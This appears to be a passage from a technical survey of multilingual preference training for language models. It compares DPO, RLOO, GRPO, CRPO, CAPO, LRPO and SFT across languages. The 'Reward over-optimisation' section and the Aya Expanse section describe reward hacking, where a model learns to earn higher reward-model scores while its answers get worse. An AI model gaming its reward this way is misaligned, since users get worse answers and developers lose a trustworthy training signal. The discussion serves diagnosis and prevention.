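Rubric scores may not be comparable across languages. A judge that reads Yoruba poorly may miss mistakes that it would penalise in French, and so score the Yoruba answers too high. A win-rate test is less affected because the same lenient judge reads both answers. Scoring answers separately can also hide small differences, since two answers may both receive a 4 even when a reader would clearly prefer one. Before comparing languages, developers would need native speakers to score a sample of answers in each one, then use those scores to check how much the judge's scale shifts.

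## Training on the pairs: offline, online and ranking methods

DPO learns only from the order of two answers, while RLOO also uses the size of their rewards. Several groups have changed the loss for training in many languages at once.

### The DPO gradient

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For DPO, that direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

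where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The bracket combines two pushes of equal strength, one raising the probability of the chosen answer and one lowering that of the rejected answer. The σ term is the pair's weight, introduced earlier. It falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.05 once the chosen answer's implicit reward is three points ahead, so a pair the model has learned has almost no further effect.

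When two answers begin with the same words, the upward and downward updates to those words cancel exactly. In the post-edited German pair described earlier, everything before *Verräter* or "turncoat" is identical, so the update falls on the word the editor corrected. Answers from two different models usually diverge within a few words, so training changes the probabilities of hundreds of words, many of which have nothing to do with why one answer is better.

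### REINFORCE Leave-One-Out

RLOO needs prompts and a reward model but no stored answers. For each prompt, the current model samples k answers, the reward model scores them, and the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\Big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The bracket compares each answer's reward with a baseline, the average reward of the other answers.

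Suppose the model writes two answers to a Turkish prompt, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. Each answer's score is its reward minus a baseline, which here is the other answer's reward. The first answer scores 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8 and becomes more likely, while the second scores −0.8 and becomes less likely. With four answers at 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the best answer's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, 0.47, so it scores +0.73.

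Without a baseline, both Turkish answers would get a positive number, and training would push up the probability of the worse one too. Subtracting the baseline doesn't distort the average update, because the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it applies to, and equal pushes on a model's own samples cancel out on average, as shown earlier. PPO estimates its baseline with an extra network, which RLOO doesn't need.

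With two samples, the formula simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big]\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

The second bracket is the same as in DPO, but the weight in front of it is half the difference between the two answers' rewards. Two answers with equal rewards therefore produce no update, whereas DPO would still raise the probability of whichever one was labelled as chosen relative to the other.

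Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a related online method, subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The two Turkish answers would get +1 and −1, and so would two answers with rewards of 12 and 4. This removes differences in reward scale between languages, but it also gives a trivial gap between rewards as much weight as a large one.

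### DPO and RLOO in 23 languages

Dang and colleagues compared DPO and RLOO starting from the SFT-only model Aya 23 8B. The DPO runs used the pairs from Command and Command R+. The RLOO runs used the same prompts, but Aya wrote two new answers to each one during training, and the reward model that had labelled the DPO pairs scored these answers. Both methods ran for two epochs (passes through the data) and updated all 8 billion parameters. Many runs took about five days on a machine with eight GPUs.

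The table gives results on the 200 Dolly prompts per language, averaged over 23 languages, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A lead is the win rate minus the loss rate. The first four numeric columns compare each trained model with the original Aya 23 8B, and the last compares the two trained models with each other.

| Training prompts | DPO wins | DPO lead | RLOO wins | RLOO lead | RLOO's lead over DPO |
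|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, English only | 43.3% | +2.7 | 46.4% | +7.5 | +4.0 |
| 50,000, five languages | 43.8% | +4.7 | 54.4% | +18.6 | +12.6 |
| 50,000, 23 languages | 47.0% | +9.9 | 54.0% | +16.0 | +9.1 |
| 230,000, 23 languages | 50.2% | +11.2 | 53.4% | +16.4 | +6.2 |

RLOO beat DPO with every training set. Its 4-point lead with English-only data could be due to chance, given the sampling error estimated earlier, but its 12.6-point lead with data in five languages could not. In the 18 languages outside those five, RLOO beat the original model by 19.4 points and DPO beat it by 3.8.

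The difference was even larger in summarisation, which the team tested in 15 languages. After training on 50,000 prompts in 23 languages, the RLOO model won 70.7% of comparisons with the original model, and the DPO model won 53.0%.

The English results were less clear. After English-only training, the RLOO model lost to the DPO model by 9 points. Dang and colleagues also suggest that DPO suffers more interference between languages, because its English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when they spread 50,000 training prompts over 23 languages instead of one. There were only 200 English test prompts, so chance could explain either result.

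RLOO worked better than DPO as this team ran them, but the comparison doesn't show which part of RLOO made the difference. The two methods used different answers, and only RLOO used the size of the scores. The KL penalty was also much weaker for RLOO, with a β of 0.01 compared with 0.5 for DPO. If the rewards are on the same scale, a reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply an answer's relative probability in the optimal model by 1.2 with DPO's β and by about 22,000 with RLOO's. Training stops long before the model reaches that optimum, but the RLOO model could still move much further from the starting model. The team searched for good settings for both methods, so a weaker penalty may simply work better for RLOO.

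### Reward over-optimisation

In most runs, the model performed best at the end of the second epoch. The exception was the RLOO run with 230,000 prompts, whose performance dropped significantly after half an epoch. The 53.4% in the table comes from the best saved version of that model, not the final one.

Dang and colleagues suspect reward over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people prefer, and it overrates some answers. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. As training continues to push scores up, the language model produces more of the overrated answers, until the scores are still rising but the answers are getting worse.

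Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to Hindi answers that end by repeating their main message. The language model samples two equally good answers, one of which does this. RLOO gives that answer +1 and the other −1, so repetition becomes more common in the next samples. The process stops only when nearly every answer ends this way, or when the KL penalty, which is weak at a β of 0.01, outweighs the extra point.

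Offline training can also exaggerate a preference, as the answers with 81 bold headings showed. But its pairs stay the same as the model changes, so the model can't find new weaknesses in the reward model.

According to the team, only the largest run degraded because it covered more prompts and languages, giving the model more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. The number of languages can't fully explain the difference, because the smaller 23-language run didn't degrade. The length of training may matter more. The large run began to degrade after half an epoch of its 230,000 prompts, or 115,000 prompts, which is about as much training as the smaller runs received in total (two epochs of 50,000 prompts, or 100,000). The smaller runs might also have degraded if they had continued.

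To catch this problem, a developer can regularly test the model with a judge unrelated to the reward model and stop training when that judge starts to rate the model's responses lower. The check has to cover each language separately, since an average over 23 languages could hide a decline in two or three.

### Online DPO in Danish

Zhang and colleagues, who developed CroCo, got a different result when they compared offline and online DPO in Danish. Offline DPO used pairs made in advance from EuroLLM-9B's own answers. In online DPO, the model generated 16 new answers to each prompt during training, and the reward model scored them to make new pairs. Offline DPO raised the average score on seven Danish tests by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the score stayed there. With online DPO, the score stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's and fluctuated more.

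They attribute the flat curve to a feedback loop in which the model keeps adapting to the reward model's biases. But a flat curve is weak evidence for that, since over-optimisation would normally make the curve rise and then fall. It looks more as if online training hardly changed what the tests measure.

The gap is also small. In the main experiments, offline DPO on Danish pairs raised the same average by 1.0 points, compared with 0.6 here, so the two offline results differ by almost as much as offline and online do in this comparison. The online run also had fewer answers to choose from, 16 rather than 64. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 64 about 2.3. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method with a reduced number of samples.

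### Offline DPO followed by online rounds in Aya Expanse

Dang, Singh and colleagues trained Aya Expanse first with offline DPO on the best and worst answers from their pool of teacher models, then with three rounds of iterative DPO. In each round, the latest model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the team trained that latest model on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO falls between offline and fully online training because the answers come from the latest model at the start of each round but aren't replaced as the model changes during the round.

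The team found that this sequence worked better than offline or online training alone. Training beyond three rounds brought little further gain, required new settings for β, and sometimes led to reward hacking, in which the model gets high scores without giving better answers.

Merging models also contributed to the result. The team trained separate models on different groups of languages and averaged their weights, repeating this at each round of preference training. Every group included English, Spanish and French, which made the models similar enough to merge well. The gains from merging were up to three times larger for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter one.

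### Why the studies disagree

The results may conflict because the offline answers came from different sources. The DPO model in the 23-language study learned from other models' answers, while CroCo's learned from its own. If the benefit comes from a model training on its own answers, RLOO had an advantage over DPO in the first study, but online DPO had little to add in the second.

Guo and colleagues trained three small models with DPO on answers from human preference datasets, and with GRPO on answers the models wrote during training. GRPO's average score over five benchmarks was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than DPO's.

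| Study | Offline answers | Online method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Two other models | RLOO | Online better in win rates |
| Guo and colleagues | Human preference datasets | GRPO | Online slightly better on benchmarks |
| Dang, Singh and colleagues | Pool of teacher models | Iterative DPO | Offline then online best |
| Zhang and colleagues | The trained model itself | Online DPO | Offline slightly better on Danish tests |

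The explanation fits the results of the four studies, since online training helped in the three whose offline answers came from other sources but not in the one that used the model's own answers. But the direct test of authorship described earlier gives the explanation little support. On average, EuroLLM gained only slightly more from its own answers than from Tiny Aya's, and in Danish it gained more from Tiny Aya's.

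The choice of test explains the disagreement at least as well. Dang and colleagues found their large RLOO advantage in open-ended answers. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in 15 languages, the original model scored 48.2%, their DPO model 48.5% and their RLOO model 48.0%. On school mathematics, DPO scored 36.1% and RLOO 35.1%. Judged by these scores alone, online training brings no benefit, which is what Zhang and colleagues concluded. The Danish comparison used similar tests of reading comprehension, knowledge and grammar, and did not measure win rates.

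Guo and colleagues' results partly fit this view. With the Qwen model, GRPO beat DPO by 5.3 points on mathematics problems that the model had to work out in writing, but the two methods scored within half a point of each other on both multiple-choice tests.

The results could depend on both which model wrote the training answers and the type of test. To separate these effects, a study would need to train Aya 23 with DPO on its own scored answers and compare it with the RLOO model on open-ended prompts. The evidence so far favours online training for open-ended answers, but it doesn't show that offline DPO on a model's own answers would do worse.

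### CRPO and CLO: ranking by language and quality

Ordinary DPO usually compares two answers in the same language, so it gives no direct signal against replying in English to a Swahili prompt, a common fault in models trained mostly on English. Cross-lingual optimization (CLO), a 2025 method, adds that signal. For a Swahili prompt, it marks the Swahili answer as chosen and an English answer as rejected, and it applies an SFT loss only to the Swahili answer. If the two answers are translations of each other, the model learns from the pair which language to use but not what makes an answer good.

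Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, combine both lessons in cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO). They start with an English preference pair and translate it, which gives four answers to each prompt. For a Swahili prompt, the intended order is good Swahili, good English, bad Swahili, bad English. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRPO}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

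The SFT part applies to the good Swahili answer, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum covers the six pairs that four answers can form. In each pair, answer i should rank above answer j, and s is an answer's implicit reward. Each logarithm is the DPO loss for one pair, so CRPO amounts to six weighted DPO comparisons plus SFT.

The weight depends on how much the two answers should differ in value and on how far apart the model currently ranks them:

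$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log(2+d)}\right|$$

G is the value assigned to an answer's intended rank, and d is the number of places between the two answers in the model's current ranking. For example, the values might be 7, 3, 1 and 0, with base-2 logarithms and a model that already ranks the answers in the intended order.

| Should rank higher | Should rank lower | Weight |
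|---|---|---|
| Good Swahili | Good English | 1.48 |
| Good Swahili | Bad Swahili | 0.79 |
| Good English | Bad Swahili | 0.74 |
| Good Swahili | Bad English | 0.49 |
| Good English | Bad English | 0.39 |
| Bad Swahili | Bad English | 0.37 |

With these values, the pair with the largest weight compares two good answers in different languages, so the model learns most strongly to reply in Swahili. The order of the third pair is debatable, because a good English answer may be more useful than a bad Swahili one to someone who reads both languages, but not to someone who reads only Swahili.

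Lee and colleagues trained three models separately for Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, using 3,000 GPT-5-translated pairs per language. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. The table shows length-controlled win rates, averaged over the five languages, against a model trained with SFT only. SFT+DPO combines an SFT loss with ordinary DPO.

| Starting model | SFT+DPO | CLO | CRPO |
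|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.1 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 41.9 | 58.4 |

CRPO scored highest in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The other two methods averaged near or below 50%, mainly because they did badly in Swahili and Bengali.

GPT-5 both translated the training answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured models that learned its own style. A separate reward model also gave CRPO's answers the highest average score in 11 of 12 comparisons, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole gain. Giving all six pairs equal weight made the results noticeably worse, which suggests that the weights matter. CRPO takes more computation than DPO because each training step processes four answers instead of two. The SFT part also teaches the model to reproduce translated text, including any translationese.

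### CAPO: weighting pairs by confidence

Pokharel and colleagues designed CAPO, or confidence-aware preference optimization, for a different problem. Tokenizers split text in some languages into many more tokens than in others, which changes the size of the log-probabilities that DPO compares. The same reward difference can therefore mean a strong preference in one language and a weak one in another. CAPO adds a ratio, which doesn't depend on that scale, and drops the reference model:

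$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w)}{\log \pi_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

The team set β to 0.1 and α to 2. They intended the ratio to grow when the model clearly prefers the chosen answer, but the formula as printed makes it shrink, because log-probabilities are negative. For example, the ratio is 0.5 if the chosen answer has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −40, but 2 if those values are swapped.

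In the second case, the ratio reduces the loss from 2.13 to 0.13, although the model prefers the wrong answer. The update would also raise the probability of the rejected answer. This could limit the damage from reversed labels, but it would also stop the model from correcting real mistakes. For long answers with similar log-probabilities, the ratio stays close to 1 and has little effect on the update.

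The ratio also makes it harder to interpret two results that Pokharel and colleagues cite in CAPO's favour. The first is a lower training loss, but when the two answers are equally probable, adding 2 inside the σ lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 before the model has learned anything. The second is an improvement of at least 16% in reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This measure suits CAPO better than DPO because neither it nor CAPO uses the reference model, whereas DPO trains a model to improve relative to its reference.

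The conversation scores given earlier, 7.40 for CAPO and 7.09 for DPO, are better evidence because a separate judge assigned them. They come from 80 conversations per language, and CAPO scored higher in six of the seven languages, though by less than 0.1 points in German and Spanish. CAPO seems to have helped in this test, but the printed formula doesn't support the team's explanation of why.

### LRPO: choosing the languages to sample

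Online methods usually sample all answers in the language of the prompt. Guo and colleagues noticed that a model may answer a question correctly in one language but not in another. They asked a small Qwen model in Japanese which city is home to Ferragamo's flagship store. It answered Rome in Japanese and English, but correctly answered Florence in French. If every sampled answer is wrong, the model can't learn the right one from comparisons between them.

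Their method, language-routed policy optimization (LRPO), samples part of each group in the language of the prompt and the rest in languages chosen by a router. The router keeps one table of scores for topics and another for regions, and picks language ℓ with probability

$$p(\ell \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{A_{\text{topic},\ell} + B_{\text{region},\ell}}{\tau}\right)$$

A and B are running averages of the rewards that answers in each language have earned. For prompts that don't concern a particular region, the router uses only A. The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls to 0.3, so the router tries many languages at first and later favors those that have earned higher rewards. During training, it increasingly chose Chinese for questions about China, and languages such as Spanish for questions about France.

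LRPO rewards an answer based on how similar its meaning is to that of a reference answer, which may be in another language. Raw similarity scores are lower for some language pairs even when the texts mean the same thing, so LRPO corrects for this using translations of known answers. An answer in the wrong language gets a reward of zero. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model.

The clearest gain was in mathematics with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The original model solved 24.9% of the problems, ordinary GRPO raised this to 32.3%, and LRPO reached 38.3%. Across all five benchmarks, LRPO's average was 1.7 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen, but only 0.1 higher for Llama and 0.2 for Gemma.

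Further tests with Qwen suggest that the learned router contributed little. It averaged 32.2, compared with 31.9 for a fixed mix with a quarter of the answers in the prompt's language and the rest in English. The SFT step before LRPO, which used a small set of examples to teach the model to answer in a requested language, mattered more. Without it, LRPO scored 30.4, the same as GRPO.

### Meta-learning across languages

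A developer with only 100 preference pairs in a language can first train on other languages and then adapt the model. In ordinary multitask training, the first stage minimises the average loss over those languages. Lin and colleagues use meta-learning instead, which looks for a starting point from which the model can learn a new language quickly. Its objective is

$$\min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_\ell\Big[\mathcal{L}_\ell\big(\omega - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_\ell(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

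where ω stands for the model's parameters and η for the size of a training step. For each training language ℓ, the algorithm takes one trial step on some of the pairs and measures the loss on others. It then adjusts the starting point to make the loss after the trial step as low as possible.

Meta-learning differs from multitask training when some languages are easier to adapt to than others. For example, a model with a single parameter ω might have a best value of 0 in French and 10 in Romanian, with a loss of ω²/2 for French and a flatter loss of (ω − 10)²/10 for Romanian. Multitask training settles at 1.7, close to French, because the French loss rises more steeply. Meta-learning with a trial step of size 0.5 settles at 3.9. One step removes half of the distance to the French optimum but only a tenth of the distance to the Romanian one, so starting closer to Romanian helps.

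Lin and colleagues apply this to DPO by meta-training the language model, and to RLHF by meta-training the reward model. They report that with 100 pairs in the target language, win rates were up to 33.4% higher than the baselines'. The table shows the DPO version's average win rates against the untrained model in French, Catalan and Romanian with more data.

| Model and target-language pairs | DPO on target language only | Multitask, then DPO | Meta-learning, then DPO |
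|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, 4,000 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 3 270M, 40,000 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, 8,000 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, 40,000 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 68.9 |

With 4,000 pairs, meta-learning scored only 1.7 points higher than multitask training on the small Gemma model, so most of the model's gain came from training on other languages. For BLOOM, meta-learning had a clearer advantage with 8,000 pairs, but multitask training did better with 40,000. Meta-learning is therefore most promising where target-language data is scarce.

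The meta-training languages didn't need to resemble the target language. When the team adapted BLOOM to French with 100 pairs, meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi worked about as well as meta-training on Romanian, Catalan, Italian and Spanish.

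## How preference training compares with supervised fine-tuning

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and most studies measure its benefit against the SFT model it started from. This comparison shows whether preference training adds anything, but not whether it beats a further round of SFT on the same prompts, which might have produced the same gain.

### Gains by stage in Aya Expanse

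Dang, Singh and colleagues measured Aya Expanse 8B's win rate against Gemma 2 9B after each training stage. After SFT on answers selected by multilingual arbitrage, the win rate was 9.1 points higher than that of the older Aya 23 model. Offline DPO and three online rounds added another 7.1 points.

Preference training therefore supplied a little under half of the total gain, but the two figures measure different things. The 9.1 points are the difference between two generations of models, so they reflect everything that changed between them, probably including the pretrained model. The 7.1 points are Aya Expanse's gain over its own earlier stage. Part of both gains may also come from merging, since the team averaged the weights of several models at each stage.

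Preference training also improved Okapi's models and Aya 23 8B after SFT, so there is good evidence that it improves on SFT alone. None of these studies compared it with putting the same effort into more SFT.

### SFT and DPO on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on EuroLLM-9B and Tiny Aya, using three training sets built from the same 20,000 prompts. For translated SFT, they machine-translated the reference answers that came with the English prompts. For best-answer SFT, they used the highest-scoring of the model's own 64 answers to each prompt. For DPO, they paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones from the same pool.

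The table shows the change in each model's average EuroEval score. In each cell, the first number comes from training on that language alone and the second from training on all seven languages together. For English, the "translated" set is the original, untranslated data.

| Language | EuroLLM, translated SFT | EuroLLM, best-answer SFT | EuroLLM, DPO | Tiny Aya, translated SFT | Tiny Aya, best-answer SFT | Tiny Aya, DPO |
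|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −5.3 / −8.5 | +0.1 / +1.3 | +1.0 / +1.1 | −4.0 / −4.6 | −4.2 / −7.4 | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| German | +0.4 / −3.8 | −2.0 / −0.9 | +1.0 / +1.2 | −4.2 / −6.9 | −5.7 / −7.6 | −0.1 / −0.1 |
| English | −0.1 / −3.9 | −0.5 / +0.2 | −0.4 / +0.3 | −2.8 / −7.9 | −6.3 / −7.0 | +0.2 / +0.4 |
| Spanish | −2.9 / −4.8 | −1.7 / −2.1 | −1.3 / +0.9 | −1.4 / −3.8 | −3.0 / −4.5 | −0.1 / −0.5 |
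| French | −2.0 / −6.6 | −1.3 / −2.7 | +0.6 / +0.8 | −5.2 / −7.2 | −6.8 / −7.2 | −0.1 / −0.3 |
| Italian | −7.6 / −9.9 | +1.2 / +5.0 | +3.6 / −1.3 | −10.7 / −11.3 | −10.6 / −10.5 | +0.4 / +0.6 |
| Dutch | −3.9 / −6.5 | −1.7 / −0.9 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −6.0 / −10.8 | −6.1 / −7.3 | −0.1 / +0.3 |
| Average | −3.1 / −6.3 | −0.8 / 0.0 | +0.7 / +0.4 | −4.9 / −7.5 | −6.1 / −7.4 | 0.0 / +0.1 |

Translated SFT lowered the score in 27 of 28 cases, by as much as 11.3 points. DPO never lowered a score by more than 1.3 points, and it raised ten of EuroLLM's 14 scores. It raised seven of Tiny Aya's scores and lowered the other seven, all by 0.6 points or less, so it avoided the damage that SFT did to Tiny Aya but didn't improve the model on these tests. Zhang and colleagues write that DPO improved Tiny Aya in 11 cases, but their table doesn't support that count.

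DPO's advantage over best-answer SFT is also less clear for EuroLLM. In joint training, best-answer SFT did better than DPO in Danish and Italian, and their averages differed by only 0.4 points.

### What the models forgot

Zhang and colleagues describe the losses from SFT as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages abilities the model already had. Tiny Aya's score on a Dutch reasoning test fell from 82.4% to 58.9% after joint translated SFT. In this test, the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects, so guessing would score 50%.

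Joint translated SFT also lowered EuroLLM's scores in languages outside the training data, by 5.7 points in Norwegian, 8.2 in Portuguese and 5.2 in Swedish. DPO raised all three scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and best-answer SFT changed them by at most 0.3.

But SFT also taught EuroLLM something, which the averages hide. The scores below come from training on one language at a time.

| Test | Original | Translated SFT | DPO |
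|---|---|---|---|
| German reading comprehension | 57.4 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| French reading comprehension | 68.4 | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| German local knowledge | 41.9 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| Dutch local knowledge | 41.9 | 29.8 | 41.3 |
| Danish grammaticality | 48.2 | 37.6 | 49.8 |

In German and French, SFT improved reading comprehension more than DPO did. A developer who needs a model to answer questions about a given document might prefer the SFT version, but one who relies on facts stored in the model would not.

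### Does translation noise explain the losses?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the two methods' losses. SFT trains the model to copy translation errors, while flaws that both answers in a pair share largely cancel out in DPO.

Suppose both answers in a pair contain the same stilted phrase, and the model gives it a log-probability of −5. In SFT, the phrase adds 5 to the loss, and training can remove most of that by making the phrase more likely. In DPO, changing the phrase's probability would shift both answers' implicit rewards by about the same amount, so it would do little to reduce the loss.

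The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't fit this experiment well. The answers in CroCo's preference pairs come from the model itself, not from a translation system, so translated SFT and DPO differ in the source of their answers as well as in the loss.

Best-answer SFT helps to separate the effect of the answers from that of the training method, because it draws on the same pool of answers as DPO. For EuroLLM, replacing the translated answers with the model's own best ones recovered about two points in single-language training and six in joint training. Switching to DPO then added 1.5 and 0.4 points, so most of the improvement came from the answers. For Tiny Aya, however, training on its own best answers worked no better than training on the translations, and switching to DPO recovered the whole loss of six or seven points. Translation noise in the answers can't explain the seven points Tiny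 Aya lost when it was trained on its own answers.

There is some direct evidence that translation hurts SFT. Training EuroLLM on only the original English answers lowered its average score in the six other languages by 1.8 points, while training it on answers translated into each language lowered the score by 3.6 points, so translation accounted for about half of the loss.

Poor target answers seem to matter too. When EuroLLM was trained by SFT on Tiny Aya's highest-scoring answers, its scores fell by an average of 4.7 points in single-language training and 6.8 in joint training. Tiny Aya's answers were therefore bad SFT targets for both EuroLLM and Tiny Aya itself. DPO on Tiny Aya's answers did not cause a similar drop for EuroLLM, which fits the claim that a relative loss is less sensitive to poor answers.

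### Was the comparison fair to SFT?

The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. With the optimizers normally used for this work, the size of a training step depends mostly on the learning rate, so each SFT step probably changed the weights about 40 times as much as a DPO step. Both methods used one pass through the data in batches of 64, or about 313 steps for 20,000 examples.

This could explain why Tiny Aya forgot so much while learning from its own answers. Picking the best of n samples shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For 64 samples, the bound is 3.2 for a whole answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. A model that learned exactly this shift would hardly change. Tiny Aya's low sampling temperature would add to the shift, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a seven-point drop. Large steps that overshoot the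 target are a more plausible cause.

The joint training results fit the same explanation. Joint training used more data and took more steps at the high learning rate, and in all 14 comparisons translated SFT did more damage there than in single-language training.

The settings have some justification, since they were chosen after tests of several learning rates, and SFT and DPO often work best at different ones. The paper also reports a check for two bugs in common training software that had lowered SFT results elsewhere, by up to 5.7 points on one mathematics model, and explains why its setup avoids both. But the published comparison includes SFT at only one learning rate. An SFT run at 5 × 10⁻⁶ would show how much of the forgetting comes from the loss itself.

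Both starting models had also already been through post-training, so the experiment tests a second round of tuning on a finished assistant. Such a model has many abilities that further tuning could damage, and it has little left to learn from 20,000 ordinary examples. The experiment provides little evidence about how to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

DPO also improved EuroEval scores only slightly, by less than a point on average. Its gains were clearer on open-ended prompts, but Zhang and colleagues compared it with SFT on such prompts only in four smaller languages, which the next section covers.

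### A closer match in Norwegian

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) removed several of these problems. They gave a pretrained Norwegian model with 11 billion parameters a short round of SFT on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to respond to requests. They then trained two versions of this model on the same Norwegian prompts, translated from English, using the same number of training samples for each.

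One version was trained with SFT on translated answers, and the other with online reinforcement learning. The second version generated eight answers to each prompt, and an AI judge scored them using the original English answer as a guide. As in GRPO, the update compared each answer's score with the group average. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning.

Five native speakers then compared answers to 100 prompts for fluency alone. The online version won 67.5% to 32.5%, counting each tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, which implies roughly 51 wins and 16 losses. The 35-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

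Native Norwegian speakers preferred the trained model's fluency to that of its judge, Mistral Nemo 12B, in 91.8% of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges, whose own scores on an automatic fluency measure ranged from 39 to 84. The trained models all scored between 92 and 94. A judge apparently doesn't need to write Norwegian well, as long as it understands the language well enough to recognise a good answer.

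SFT was much more sensitive to the source of its data. On the same measure, the SFT model scored 85.7 when a 73-billion-parameter translation model had prepared the answers, and 75.5 when they came from NLLB 3.3B, the translator used for the two-model pairs described earlier. Translated text lowered fluency even when it was used before the online training. A model whose initial SFT used 1,000 English conversations had a final fluency score of 94.2, compared with 91.0 for one whose initial SFT used a translation of them.

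This is strong evidence against SFT on translated answers when fluency matters, but weaker evidence for preference training itself. The online version wasn't trained on any translated answers, while almost all the SFT version's Norwegian training data was translated. SFT on the model's own best Norwegian answers might also have kept it fluent. The annotators also ignored correctness, so their judgments don't show which version was more helpful.

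### Tiny Aya's case for SFT

Good target answers make SFT more attractive, and Tiny Aya's developers put most of their effort into SFT. For part of the training data, they used FusioN, the method described earlier that combines the best parts of several teachers' answers. The teachers were Gemma 3 27B, Command A and DeepSeek-V3, and Command A also combined the answers. Through SFT, the small model can learn from an answer that may be better than what it or any single teacher would have written.

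Salamanca and colleagues followed SFT with a minimal preference phase that taught the model its name and the languages it supports, and maintained its safety behaviour. They kept it short to prevent catastrophic forgetting and to make the model easier for others to adapt.

Tiny Aya was competitive for its size. On translated everyday prompts in 66 languages, an AI judge gave it an average rubric score of 86.9 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Gemma 3 4B and 81.1 for Qwen3.5 4B. On harder prompts, many about code and mathematics, it scored 67.4, below Qwen3.5 4B's 76.7. A model can evidently do well in many languages with little preference training, though these scores don't show whether more would have helped.

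CroCo partly tests this, because it applied DPO to Tiny Aya and hardly changed the model's EuroEval averages. Preference training therefore need not cause the forgetting that Tiny Aya's developers feared, at least when it is offline and uses a low learning rate. But EuroEval covered only seven European languages, and Tiny Aya supports 70. DPO on Danish and Italian could have damaged the model's Khmer or Yoruba without affecting these scores.

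FusioN needs strong teachers, but it can give a model knowledge and wording that it lacks. Preference pairs made from the model's own answers require only a reliable way to rank those answers, but they are limited to what the model can already write.

### On-policy self-distillation

A third option learns from reference answers, as SFT does, but trains on text the model writes itself. In on-policy self-distillation, one model plays two roles. The student sees only the prompt x and writes an answer y. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also sees helpful extra material c, such as a reference answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of the student's answer:

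$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here π_T is the teacher and D measures how far apart the two distributions are, usually with a form of KL divergence.

Suppose the student is asked in Danish when a bridge opened, and the reference answer is a clumsy translation with the right year. The student starts a fluent Danish sentence. When it reaches the date, the teacher gives the correct year a high probability because it has seen the reference, and the student learns to do the same without having to copy the clumsy sentence. The teacher may still pick up some of the reference's wording, so the method would reduce translationese but might not eliminate it.

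*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compares self-distillation with SFT on English tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters was taught facts about events that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. Self-distillation also preserved more of the model's earlier ability when it learned new skills. The method relies on the model's ability to use an example in its prompt, which improves with size. On science questions, self-distillation scored lower than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion.

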